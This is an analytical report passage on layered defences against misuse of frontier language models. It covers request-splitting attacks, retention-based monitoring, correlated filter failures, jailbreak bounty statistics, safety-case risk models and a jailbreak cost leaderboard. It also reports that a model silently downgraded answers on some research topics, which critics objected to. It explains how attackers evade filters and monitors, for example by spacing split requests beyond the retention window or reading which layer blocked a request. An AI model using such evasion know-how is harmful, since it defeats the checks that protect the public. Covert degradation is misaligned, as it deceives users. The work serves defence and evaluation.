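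The study compared ten policies: one that did nothing, eight realistic defences, and one that received an exact list of what every request provided. An acceptable policy could block at most 1% of the matched harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. On 11 families of tasks that the defences had never encountered, attacks against the policies within both limits succeeded at least 99% of the time after one attempt and 100% after two.

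Some policies stopped far more attacks by blocking far more customers. One cut the attack success rate on the new families to 2.5% but refused 65% of the matched harmless requests. The policy with the exact list stopped every attack when it added up requests from all users, but it also refused 22% of the matched requests in the main test. When it instead kept a separate record for each linkable group, attackers with new identities always succeeded.

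Five of the eight scoring methods separated requests for the 365 pieces from ordinary traffic almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.969, so misunderstanding the requests was not why the realistic defences failed. But once the team removed a tell-tale phrase from the harmless requests, none of the methods did much better than chance at identifying which of the matching requests belonged to the attack.

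The team ensured this by making the attacker's requests interchangeable with the harmless ones. The experiment therefore measures what happens when attackers leave no trace, and gives little evidence about how many attackers can avoid leaving one. The testers who attacked the clustering monitor did leave traces. Sun and colleagues included a version of that monitor, but it blocked nothing at the chosen threshold, so the result is weak evidence against the original design.

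The success rates also depend on how many harmless users want the same pieces. When the team kept only one matched harmless request for each attack request, the best policy within the limits held attackers' success rate to about 40% after one attempt, but the rate rose to 84% after five.

In another test, an attacker that learned only from whether its requests passed had a median success rate of 99.4% over 3,072 combinations of settings. An attacker with a fixed strategy reached 47.2%. The defences stayed the same throughout, and a provider that kept changing its filters might slow down an attacker that learns.

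### Assumptions and remedies

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that public data do not show how often attackers secretly combine answers or how well providers can link accounts. Their tasks are artificial and concern only cybersecurity. Their theory also assumes that attackers can create new identities and retry for free, which their proposed remedies would change.

One remedy is to link requests reliably through payment records, reputation or credentials that preserve privacy. A credential could, for example, prove that someone has only one account without revealing who they are. Reliable linkage helps the provider recognise more of the requests whose answers are being combined. Even perfect linkage of accounts to people would not expose two people who share their answers, though each extra accomplice makes the attack riskier and harder to organise.

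Another option is to make new identities expensive, although honest new users would have to pay too. As with the account suspensions described earlier, the price matters most when the filters also catch many attempts. If all four pieces of a task pass at the first attempt, the attacker needs only four accounts, which cost $1,200 even at $300 each.

A provider can also control what happens to the answers. It can restrict the tools a model may use, limit an agent's permissions to one approved project, or run generated code in an isolated environment that it runs itself. Records of what the code does are evidence that the request log doesn't contain. These controls suit agents that act on a user's behalf, but they can do little about written advice, which anyone can copy into another document.

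### Thirty days of stored conversations

Linking requests over time requires a record of them, but many business customers had chosen zero data retention, under which the provider analyses each request and then discards it. In June 2026, Anthropic ended this option for its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days. The company predicted that the policy would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" (quoted in Metz, *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*).

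Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across several sessions and accounts, so the company needs to compare them over time. Anthropic had also found attackers using business customers' stolen credentials, which is hard to detect without a record of normal use. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) notes that Anthropic argues for keeping data for a meaningful period but doesn't explain why it should be 30 days.

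The retention period matters because a monitor can only link requests that are still stored. If an attacker splits a task into four parts and sends one every 11 days, a 30-day record never contains more than three of them. Sending all four takes 33 days, which some attackers would find too slow.

Many customers accepted the security argument but still couldn't use the models. They had to notify their own clients and change contracts to add Anthropic as another company that held their data. Some also worked under rules about who may read privileged legal documents, confidential financial information or reports on drug safety. They objected more to Anthropic's employees doing the review than to the review itself.

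### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic responded on 1 September 2026 by announcing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which moves the record to the customer's own cloud storage. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with zero retention. The public beta opened on 23 November. The 30-day requirement remains, according to Metz, but customers can now meet it with storage they control.

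Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) draws on the product's documentation to describe the stored records, which may include prompts, answers and the model's reasoning. The customer controls the encryption keys, access rules and audit logs, but its staff can't read the records directly because they are in a protected format. The cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which periodically scans the records for signs of a sophisticated attack.

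When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a report called a Safety Case. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi) lists the report's contents as the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. The report contains no prompts or answers. Anthropic receives an alert and some metadata but can't read the conversations. The customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts, presumably in its own logs, and reports back to Anthropic. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) adds that on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud provider operates the safeguards and the data stays within the provider's systems.

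This division of work suits a customer whose credentials someone has stolen, or whose AI agent has gone beyond its instructions, because the customer is then the victim and wants to know. It works less well if the customer is the attacker. The attacker would then be responsible for the detailed review, and Anthropic would have to decide what to do from the metadata. Limiting the system to eligible organisations reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since a dishonest employee might read the alerts.

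In September, Help Net Security pointed out that Anthropic hadn't disclosed how long a period of traffic the software analyses at once. In its announcement, the company gave no detection or false-alarm rate and didn't explain how the software would link an attack spread over two customers who each hold their own records and keys. Such an attack would look much like the two worlds of Sun and colleagues unless the alerts reveal a connection.

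Exame reports that on Anthropic's own platform the system covers requests through the Messages API, the main programming interface, but doesn't automatically cover uploaded files, batch results or sessions of Anthropic's managed agents. After the September announcement, Mint's *Anthropic data retention policy changed* reported that the June policy still applied to non-enterprise customers. Anthropic doesn't charge for the safeguards, but customers pay their cloud provider for the storage.

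### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI had taken the opposite position on retention two weeks before Anthropic's announcement. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026), OpenAI promises eligible API customers that it won't keep prompts or answers after processing a request. It acknowledges that its existing safety systems for these customers judge each interaction separately and that some serious risks may become visible only across several. It therefore previews Private Safety Processing, which is meant to strengthen safeguards across interactions while maintaining zero retention.

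Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI was testing the system with early customers and would receive only a narrowly defined safety signal from it. According to Collab365's *OpenAI keeps Zero Data Retention while expanding safety checks*, OpenAI planned a wider release and a technical paper for September. Metz reports that by November OpenAI was also testing a way to hide prompts and answers from the company while its systems process them.

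According to OpenAI's documentation, some API functions may store data that an application needs, even for customers with zero data retention.

Both companies want alerts that leave out the text that triggered them, but Anthropic requires the customer to keep the transcripts for a month, which lets the monitoring software search them again after the provider learns of a new kind of attack. A system that keeps only scores or summaries between interactions exposes less if someone steals its records, but nobody can recheck those interactions for a pattern that the original filters missed.

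## How much protection the layers add together

If two filters each miss 5% of attacks and their misses are independent, both miss 5% of 5% of attacks, which is 0.25%, or one in 400. A third filter of the same quality would make it one in 8,000. But filters that read the same text rarely miss independently, so an attack that gets past one is usually more likely to get past the next.

Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the two miss rates and $\rho$ the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if both filters always miss the same attacks. The share of attacks that get past both is

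$$q_{12} = q_1 q_2 + \rho\sqrt{q_1(1-q_1)\,q_2(1-q_2)}.$$

If two filters each miss 5% of attacks and their misses have a correlation of 0.3, both filters miss 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.0475, or 1.7%, of attacks. That is nearly seven times the rate expected if the misses were independent. When the first filter misses an attack, the second misses it 34% of the time instead of 5%. The relative error from assuming independence grows as the filters improve. If each filter misses 1% of attacks, the same correlation makes joint misses about 31 times as common as they would be if misses were independent.

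Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, advise researchers to value safety techniques that fail in unusual ways, even if they are somewhat less reliable. They are writing about how to make AI systems themselves behave safely, but the advice applies to filters too. Suppose a provider already has a filter that misses 5% of attacks. If it adds a second filter that misses 20%, independently of the first, 1.0% of attacks get past both. If it instead adds one that misses only 5%, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.3 with the first filter's, 1.7% get past both.

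### Why filters miss the same attacks

Software engineers met this problem when they tried to make critical programs safer by having separate teams each write a version. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) describes an experiment with 27 versions of one program, many of which shared faults. A system built from three of them could be far less reliable than multiplying their failure rates would suggest, and how much less depended on which three the designer picked.

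Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how this can happen even if the teams never speak to each other. Some inputs are simply harder than others. In Littlewood's example, it is harder to program an aircraft's controls for a landing in severe wind shear than for level flight in calm weather. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input $x$. The probability that two versions both fail on a random input is then

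$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term is the probability that the versions would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice the versions fail together more often than that.

The same thing happens with filters. Suppose 5% of attacks are hard, and each of two filters misses 57% of those but only 2.3% of the rest. On any particular attack, the filters err independently. Each misses 5% of attacks overall, and both miss 1.7%, so the correlation of 0.3 comes entirely from the mixture of hard and easy attacks. About 97% of the joint misses are hard attacks. A third such filter would cut the joint misses only from 1.7% to 0.9%, whereas multiplying by its 5% miss rate would give a twentyfold reduction.

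Filters for language models can fail on the same inputs because they may share a base model and training examples. Cunningham and colleagues trained Anthropic's activation probe on graded labels from another filter, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4. The probe could have picked up that classifier's mistakes, though its scores still agreed less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Buying filters from different companies may help less than it appears to. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about AI models that write, defend and test software, cites research in which different models' errors became more alike as the models grew more capable.

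### Filters with different weaknesses

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to versions that teams build by deliberately different methods. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, and the joint miss rate is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = q_A\,q_B + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

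The covariance between two filters' miss rates can be negative, in which case fewer attacks get past both than if their misses were independent. If filter A does poorly on one 5% of attacks and filter B on a different 5%, they can each still miss 5% overall while only 0.18% of attacks get past both, compared with 0.25% under independence.

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied this to systems that detect network intrusions. They distinguish three ways designers can make defences differ, which are to keep the components apart, build them by different methods, or choose each one because it is strong where the others are weak. In a moderation pipeline, running two filters on separate servers keeps one crash from disabling both but does nothing against a jailbreak. Having one filter read text and another read activations would be an example of using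 different methods. Training a new filter mainly on attacks that the existing ones missed would be an example of the third approach, and probably the most useful of these options.

It requires the provider to measure miss rates separately for each kind of attack. Littlewood and Strigini show that such figures also give an upper bound that doesn't depend on the correlation within each kind:

$$P(\text{both miss}) \le \sum_i P(C_i)\,\min(q_{A|i},\, q_{B|i}),$$

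where $P(C_i)$ is the share of attacks that belong to kind $i$. With different weaknesses, the bound is 2.3%. If both filters struggle with the same attacks it is 5%, no better than one filter alone. Two overall miss rates of 5% can't distinguish these cases. The provider also has to know the kinds in advance, and a new sort of jailbreak may be hard for both filters.

### An attacker who looks for the hard cases

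All these formulas average over a fixed mix of attacks, but attackers control the mix, as Littlewood and Strigini point out. If both filters are weak against the same kind of attack, someone who uses only that kind gets past both 32% of the time, rather than the average of 1.7%.

| | Same weakness | Different weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Each filter misses | 5% | 5% |
| Both miss, average attack | 1.7% | 0.18% |
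| Both miss, attacker's best kind | 32% | 1.3% |

An attacker who doesn't know the weak spot beforehand would still get through about once in 60 attempts by trying methods at random. The successful attempt would almost certainly be of the hard kind, so the next attempt of that kind would again have about a 32% chance of getting through.

The last row of the table matters more than the middle one. Against an average attack, filters with different weaknesses are about nine times as effective as filters with the same weakness, and against an attacker who chooses well they are about 25 times as effective. A correlation measured on the attacker's chosen attacks can also be misleading. The two filters err independently on the hard kind of attack, so their correlation is zero, yet a third of those attacks succeed.

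### Searching for a method that works

Littlewood and Strigini treat the time before the first successful intrusion separately from the time after it, because intruders who find a hole may exploit it intensively until someone closes it. Attackers of a language model likewise first search for a method that works and then use it.

During the search, let each attempt succeed with probability $p$. If it fails, the provider suspends the account with probability $d$, and otherwise the attacker tries again. The probability $s$ of succeeding before the suspension satisfies

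$$s = p + (1-p)(1-d)\,s,$$

because after a failure without a suspension the attacker is back where they started. Solving for $s$ gives

$$s = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,d}.$$

Cunningham's testers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, which gives $p = 1/198{,}000$. If we assume that $d$ is 1%, an account lasts about 100 attempts. The chance of success is then 0.05% per account, 4.9% over 100 accounts and about 40% over 1,000. Halving $p$ or doubling $d$ lowers the chance over 1,000 accounts to about 22%. The two changes have nearly the same effect because $s$ is almost exactly $p/d$ when $p$ is this small. A provider can choose whichever is cheaper, and quicker suspensions may well cost less than a filter that is twice as hard to fool.

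The 40% is a rough figure because $p$ rests on a single success. Over the plausible range for $p$, the chance across 1,000 accounts runs from about 1% to 94%. Comparisons with Anthropic's earlier systems are similarly weak. The cascade of two text classifiers had five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts, which would give a 58% chance across 1,000 accounts. But at that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce at most one success nearly half the time, so the newer system's better result could be luck. The original pair of filters had 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, which would give an 85% chance and is stronger evidence of a real difference.

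The testing programme may also understate what skilled people can do. No participant found a method that got the cascade to give fully detailed answers to all the target questions, but Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with much effort and automated tools.

The model breaks down when attackers learn, because it treats every account as a fresh start. An attacker whose account is suspended still keeps what they learned from it. Suppose the attacker learns enough from each lost account to raise $p$ by 1%. Over 300 accounts, the chance of success is then 61% instead of 14%, and over 1,000 it is practically certain. The provider can also learn from suspended accounts. If it used each one to lower $p$ by 1%, the attacker's total chance of success would never exceed 4.9%, however many accounts they opened. Over a long campaign, the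 outcome depends more on which side learns faster than on the starting values of $p$ and $d$.

### Using the method

An attacker who has found a working method still has to collect the answers. Anthropic expects a non-expert to need dozens of them over weeks or months, so take 50. The live filters no longer help, because the method gets past them. What remains is an offline check, a conversation monitor or a reviewer. Let $c$ be the probability that one of these notices any given answer, and suppose the provider then repairs the weakness at once. The probability that the attacker gets everything is

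$$(1-c)^{50}.$$

This is 7.7% if $c$ is 5% and 0.5% if $c$ is 10%. Doubling the chance of detection during use cuts the attacker's chance of success by a factor of 15, because the attacker has to escape notice 50 times in a row, whereas doubling the chance of suspension during the search didn't quite halve it.

An attacker with 1,000 accounts has about a 3% chance (40% × 7.7%) of succeeding in the whole campaign. Halving $p$ reduces this to 1.7%, and doubling $c$ reduces it to 0.2%. A provider with money for only one improvement should therefore consider the slow monitors before the live filters.

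How much protection detection adds depends on how the provider responds. If the provider only suspends the account, the attacker opens another and continues with the same method. At a detection rate of 5% per answer, an attacker seeking fifty answers would lose two or three accounts on average, which is trivial compared with the effort of finding the method.

The calculation assumes that the monitor has an independent 5% chance of detecting each answer. But suppose it detects half the answers for one attack method in ten and none for the other nine. Its average detection rate is still 5%, yet the attacker gets all 50 answers about 90% of the time instead of 7.7%. A monitor that reads the same text as the live filters, with a similar model, may well miss exactly the methods that get past them. Checks on other evidence, such as a sudden change in what an account asks about, are less likely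 to miss the same methods.

Limits on use don't require anyone to recognise the attack. A cap on flags does nothing while the method produces no flags, but a provider could cap the number of answers each unvetted account gets on the most sensitive subjects. At five answers a day, the attacker would need ten days to get all 50, which gives the slower checks time to run.

If the attacker publishes the method, other people can use it without searching for one themselves, but their use also increases the chance of detection. If each answer has a 5% chance of being detected, the provider notices after 20 uses on average, regardless of how many people are involved.

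### Connecting the layers

The calculations so far kept $p$ and $d$ constant, but a provider can connect the layers so that suspicious activity detected by one makes the others stricter. Flags count towards the account's limit, a high conversation score lowers the thresholds for the next exchange, and confirmed attacks become training data for the filters.

Anthropic's *Our approach to user safety* describes such a connection. The company may temporarily make its filters more sensitive for users who repeatedly violate its policies, and removes the restriction after a period with few or no violations. If the more sensitive filters halved $p$ and doubled $d$, an attacker who faced them from the start would have a 12% chance over 1,000 accounts instead of 40%. The real benefit would be smaller, since each new account starts with the ordinary filters.

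Layers that rely on other layers' results can fail together. If the conversation monitor only adds up the filters' scores and the account limit only counts their flags, an attack that fools the filters gets past all three layers, because only the filters read the exchange. At least one slower monitor should therefore read the transcript itself, without relying on the earlier scores.

Honest users can also get stuck in the stricter mode. Suppose a biologist triggers a filter on 2% of her requests, and the stricter mode raises this to 6% and ends only after 100 requests in a row without a flag. She would have a 13% chance of getting through any 100 requests without a flag under the ordinary threshold, but only a 0.2% chance under the stricter one. She may therefore stay in the stricter mode almost indefinitely, even though her behaviour hasn't changed. The provider can avoid this by using the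 ordinary threshold to decide when the stricter mode ends, which requires no extra computation because the filter's score is the same.

Retraining needs a similar safeguard. A person or a careful model should confirm each flagged case before the provider uses it as an example of harm. In the earlier example, at most 100 of the 5,000 daily flags were correct, so training on all of them would mostly teach the filters to repeat their false alarms. Training every filter on the same confirmed cases will also make the filters more alike. Keeping some cases for only one filter makes the others slightly less accurate but may preserve more of the differences between the filters.

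### What a block reveals

Each blocked request gives the attacker some information, and how much depends on what the provider shows. With a lock that has three wheels of 100 positions each, someone who learns only whether the lock opens may have to try a million combinations. If each wheel clicks when it is right, 300 tries are enough. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) beat a layered test pipeline one layer at a time when they could see which layer had blocked each request.

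The obvious defence is to give the same refusal message whichever layer caused the block. The timing has to match too, because an immediate refusal points to a filter that reads only the request. The provider would therefore have to delay quick refusals to match slow ones, which wastes some of an honest user's time. If the product streams its answers, the provider can't hide where an answer stops.

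Uniform refusals also make it harder for developers to deal with mistaken blocks. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API safety filters* advises developers to write software that detects a block, retries with the older Sonnet 4 and logs the incident, so they can look for patterns in the false positives. The software can't do this if a filter's block looks like an ordinary refusal by the model. Anthropic also uses developers' reports to improve the filters.

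A reasonable compromise is to tell users which subject triggered the block, which attackers already know, but not which layer blocked the request. The provider could give vetted customers more detail, since they have more to lose if they misuse it.

A provider can hide a block completely by returning a worse answer without notice. A novice attacker who can't judge the answer may not realise that anything happened, but an honest novice may not either. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the unannounced downgrades of Fable 5, which Anthropic ended in June 2026, affected some requests about training advanced language models. Critics objected that the downgrades interfered with benchmarking and public-interest research, and one of them, Lambert, called a model that behaves this way "categorically misaligned".

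Anthropic's written policy may still allow such measures. ConductAtlas' commentary *Anthropic Usage Policy* quotes a clause that lets the company block or modify outputs when a request breaks the rules, and warns that this could happen without the user's knowledge.

Delaying sanctions is a more defensible way to withhold information, because the attacker can't easily tell which attempt caused a suspension. The added risk depends on the length of the delay. In the search model, a random delay of up to 20 attempts raises the attacker's chance of success over 1,000 accounts only from 40% to 43%. The eight-hour delay considered earlier allows more than 900 extra attempts per account at the testers' pace, which raises that chance to more than 99%. So delays should be short, or the provider should apply stricter filters in the meantime. An honest user loses nothing by a short delay, provided that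 the suspension notice still names the broad rule and explains how to appeal.

### How quickly the provider repairs a weakness

The calculation for the use of a method assumed that the provider repaired the weakness at once. With a limit of five sensitive answers a day and a 5% chance of detecting each, a repair that takes one day raises the attacker's chance of getting all 50 answers from 7.7% to only about 10%. If the repair takes a week, the chance is nearly one half, and if it takes ten days, the attacker always finishes. Without the limit, the attacker could collect all 50 answers in an afternoon, before even a one-day repair was complete.

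In Clymer and colleagues' safety case, a hypothetical developer adds newly discovered jailbreaks to the training data and updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours. It tries to find jailbreaks early by searching the internet, paying people who report them, and buying them on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay. It also keeps testing after release, because many more people are then looking for weaknesses.

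Some weaknesses will take longer than a day to repair, and the safety case allows the developer a month to bring the risk back under control. To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer's team simulated a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. In the simulation, the risk takes three months to cross the developer's limit, because novices need a long time to turn the model's answers into a finished weapon. If the repair fails, the developer still has time to restrict access to the model.

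The three-month figure comes from example values, not measurements. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak attracts no additional attackers, which seems optimistic for one posted publicly. If a few answers are enough to cause serious harm, a month is much too long, and Clymer and colleagues leave that case unsolved.

A filter repaired in a hurry can be too narrow or too broad. If it recognises only the reported wording, attackers can quickly find a variant that gets through. An overly broad filter blocks honest users, as when Anthropic's repair of Fable 5's cybersecurity filters blocked routine coding. Providers should test a hurried repair on ordinary traffic before release and plan a second, more careful version.

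### False alarms from every layer

The comparison at the start of this section did not count any drawbacks of the second filter, but each filter that can block on its own adds false alarms. Littlewood and Strigini note the same problem for network defences, along with the expense of owning and running another system.

A fair comparison keeps the total number of false alarms constant. Suppose one filter misses 5% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. To add a second filter of the same quality without blocking more honest users, the provider has to make both less sensitive, so that each has a false-positive rate of at most 0.05%. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, each filter then misses 7.4% of attacks. If their misses have a correlation of 0.3, 2.6% of attacks get past both. The second filter therefore cuts misses roughly in half, while simply multiplying the original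 miss rates would predict a cut to a twentieth.

Overlapping false alarms block fewer answers in total, because a user loses only one answer when both filters wrongly flag the same exchange. But the overlap also concentrates the losses on a few people, since the same biologists trigger several filters and then reach the account limit too. A provider that adds a layer should measure both the share of all exchanges it blocks and the number of users who lose more than, say, one answer in 50.

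## Testing the whole pipeline

The calculations in the previous section depend on a few numbers, such as the chance that one attempt succeeds, and a provider can only measure them by attacking its own pipeline. The easiest way is to replay recorded jailbreaks. When Cunningham and colleagues did this with their activation probe, about 1.4% of the attacks got past it.

Replaying recorded attacks usually makes a defence look better than it is. The attackers wrote their prompts for an earlier system and stopped changing the wording once an attack succeeded. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a human attack as a four-step loop in which the attacker proposes a prompt, scores the result, selects what looks promising and updates the strategy. A replay reuses the prompts, but nobody carries out the other three steps against the new defence.

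To include those steps, a developer needs a red team, which is a group of people paid to attack its system who can respond to what they see. The same paper reports a contest with $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges, and notes that humans are often the most effective attackers. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) explains that most researchers outside industry could not afford large-scale human testing, so they relied on automated benchmarks. Replays are still a quick way to check whether a new version of a filter has lost an ability the old one had.

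### Anthropic's red-team protocol

Cunningham's team tested four versions of Anthropic's safeguards with largely the same procedure, which they took from Sharma's team:

1. Participants receive access to the guarded model and eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
2. They look for a single strategy that gets detailed answers to all eight.
3. A language model lists the important details in an unguarded model's answers and checks how many of them appear in the participant's answers.
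4. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if more than five of its answers score at least half as high as the unguarded model's.

The maximum reward ranged from $25,000 to $35,000, and participants earned more for answering more questions. In the later rounds, each answer with at least three quarters of the detail that an unguarded model would give raised the reward by a further 5%.

| System | Guarded model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand (95% interval) | Traffic refused |
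|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 (0.010–0.032) | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 (0.001–0.032) | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 (0.003–0.021) | 0.036% |
| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 (0.0001–0.028) | 0.050% |

The intervals don't come from the paper. They assume that participants find vulnerabilities independently and at a steady rate.

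### How much the counts prove

The production system's rate is about a quarter of the first system's, but the intervals overlap widely because the lower rate is based on one success. Intervals can overlap even when a difference is real, so a direct comparison is fairer. The two systems had 14 vulnerabilities between them, and the production system received 22% of their combined queries. If both were equally hard to break, there would still be about a 15% chance of the production system having at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities.

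The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems as a group. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the first system's rate. Chance alone would produce a result this favourable only about 4% of the time. The counts are too small to rank the three against each other.

Separating the intervals of the first and last systems would take far more testing. If the production system's rate stayed the same, participants would need to make about 1.6 million queries, finding about eight vulnerabilities, which would take some 14,000 hours at their previous pace. Even finding none in 198,000 queries wouldn't have separated the intervals, because the true rate could still be as high as 0.015 per thousand. The real uncertainty is probably greater, since one skilled participant can find several related weaknesses.

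The tests also differed in ways unrelated to the filters, including which model was guarded. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this change matters little, because earlier work found that the system's robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. That seems plausible, although a more capable model may be better at following a disguised request.

The changes to the programme are harder to dismiss. For the last two systems, the team replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward and gave participants the old questions with their grading lists for practice, all of which should have made vulnerabilities easier to find. But the team also stopped charging attempts against participants' credits, which may have encouraged careless attempts and so lowered the rate per query. It also paid less for attacks that answered only some of the questions, so participants had less reason to submit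 an attack that answered six of the eight, even though it would still count as high-risk.

The refusal rates aren't directly comparable either, because the figures for the first three systems come from their first week in use, while the last comes from the shadow deployment, which blocked nothing. When a live system blocks a request, the user often rephrases it and tries again, which can add refusals that wouldn't appear in a shadow deployment.

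Figures for hours can also mislead, depending on whether they include failed attempts. The one person who succeeded in attacking the production system needed 30 hours, but all the participants together spent an estimated 1,736 hours, which is the total effort per success.

Only experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, so a bounty can miss them. A bounty measures what participants can do in the time they are willing to spend for the prize. A provider that worries about better-equipped attackers has to hire testers with similar skills and resources.

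### From effort to risk

Clymer and colleagues explain how a provider could use red-team results to judge whether its model is safe enough to release, which it can't judge from a count of vulnerabilities. Their explanation is part of an example safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated limit.

Experts first write a set of requests representing what a novice would need to ask during a harmful project. Each member of the red team then tries to get these requests answered. The developer plots the number answered against the hours spent evading the safeguards, which gives one effort curve per person.

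The main test includes every safeguard except account bans, because real bans would keep interrupting the search and make the results erratic. Instead, the system notifies the tester when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty, based on the separate test, described earlier, of how long it takes to get a new account.

The developer combines the curves into $E(r)$, the time needed to evade the safeguards for $r$ requests. If a novice with an unguarded model makes $Q$ requests per hour, they reach request $r$ after $r/Q$ hours. The safeguards delay the same progress:

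$$p_{\text{guarded}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{unguarded}}(r/Q),$$

where $p(t)$ is the probability that a novice who spends $t$ hours succeeds. The expected harm per year is then

$$R = a\,D \int_0^\infty p(t)\, f_T(t)\, dt.$$

Here $a$ is the number of attempts a year, $D$ is the damage from one success, and $f_T$ describes how much time novices are willing to spend. The developer calculates $R$ with the guarded model and again with no model. The difference is the risk the model adds.

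Suppose a project takes 200 hours and 50 requests with an unguarded model. With the safeguards on, the red team needs 150 hours to get the 50 answers and would lose ten accounts, each of which takes five hours to replace, so $E(50)$ is 200 hours and the whole project takes 400. Suppose 20 novices start such a project each year, 30% of them would put in 200 hours but only 10% would put in 400, and one in 20 of those who finish succeeds. The safeguards then cut the expected number of successes from 0.3 a year to 0.1. If the project takes 600 hours without any model and 4% of novices would persist that long, there would be 0.04 successes a year anyway, so the guarded model adds 0.06.

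These estimates can suddenly become outdated. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak that also avoids bans, $E(50)$ falls almost to zero and the expected number of successes returns to 0.3. The hypothetical developer therefore recalculates the risk as it gets results from post-release testing. Its one-month repair period starts when the estimate is on course to exceed the limit.

The red team's results are useful only if its members try hard. Clymer and colleagues recommend paying contractors a bonus for success, replacing those who do much worse than their peers, and excluding anyone who holds shares in the developer. The test also has to simulate how quickly the developer would repair its defences. A tester with a new universal jailbreak could get every answer in one sitting, before a daily update reaches the filters, whereas a novice could use only a few answers a day. In the example,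 the developer therefore repairs the test system after 24 hours or three answered requests, whichever comes first.

The method's weak point is its data on novices, because nobody has measured how long they persist. If 20% of novices, rather than 10%, would spend 400 hours, the expected number of successes doubles. Clymer and colleagues call their version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and warn that very cautious assumptions could lead to constant false alarms. The method also assumes that safeguards reduce risk only by taking up an attacker's time. It is probably better for detecting whether risk has risen since last month than for establishing whether risk is below a fixed limit.

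### The cost of a jailbreak in dollars

The research organisation FAR.AI uses money as its measure. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested models from four companies by combining 67 known jailbreak techniques. They chose 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500. A combination counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of 72 harmful requests in one of five domains. To save money, the team first tried each combination on eight requests and continued only with those that worked on at least half.

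| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 by expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

The random search costs so little for the first two models that budget would hardly hinder anyone with the team's tools. The expert's combinations were universal 12 times as often as the random ones on Grok and about 26 times as often on Gemini, so skill would probably lower the cost further. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls frontier AI "only as safe as its weakest model". An attacker blocked by one provider can try another, at least for help that both models can give.

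The $14,200 figure is an estimated lower bound on the average cost of a successful attack. When 1,000 random combinations produce no success, the expected number of successes could still be as high as three, at 95% confidence. An attacker would then have to try at least 333 combinations on average, and trying 333 would cost an estimated $14,200. The true cost could be far higher, or no combination might work at all.

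The $14,200 figure is also a rough estimate. Timm and colleagues give it for different companies' models. They also give it for two kinds of attacker, one who tests every combination on 103 requests and one who discards hopeless combinations after eight requests, although the second should pay only about a thirteenth as much. The figure therefore looks more like a common cap than an estimate for a particular model. It is less than half of the $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues allow their novice.

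The leaderboard leaves out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which Timm and colleagues say can be particularly effective against the most robust systems. It measures whether answers are detailed and relevant, but not whether they are correct. The dollar figures cover only model use by someone who already has the team's tools, not the labour of building those tools or the price of replacing banned accounts. All the test requests are harmful, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

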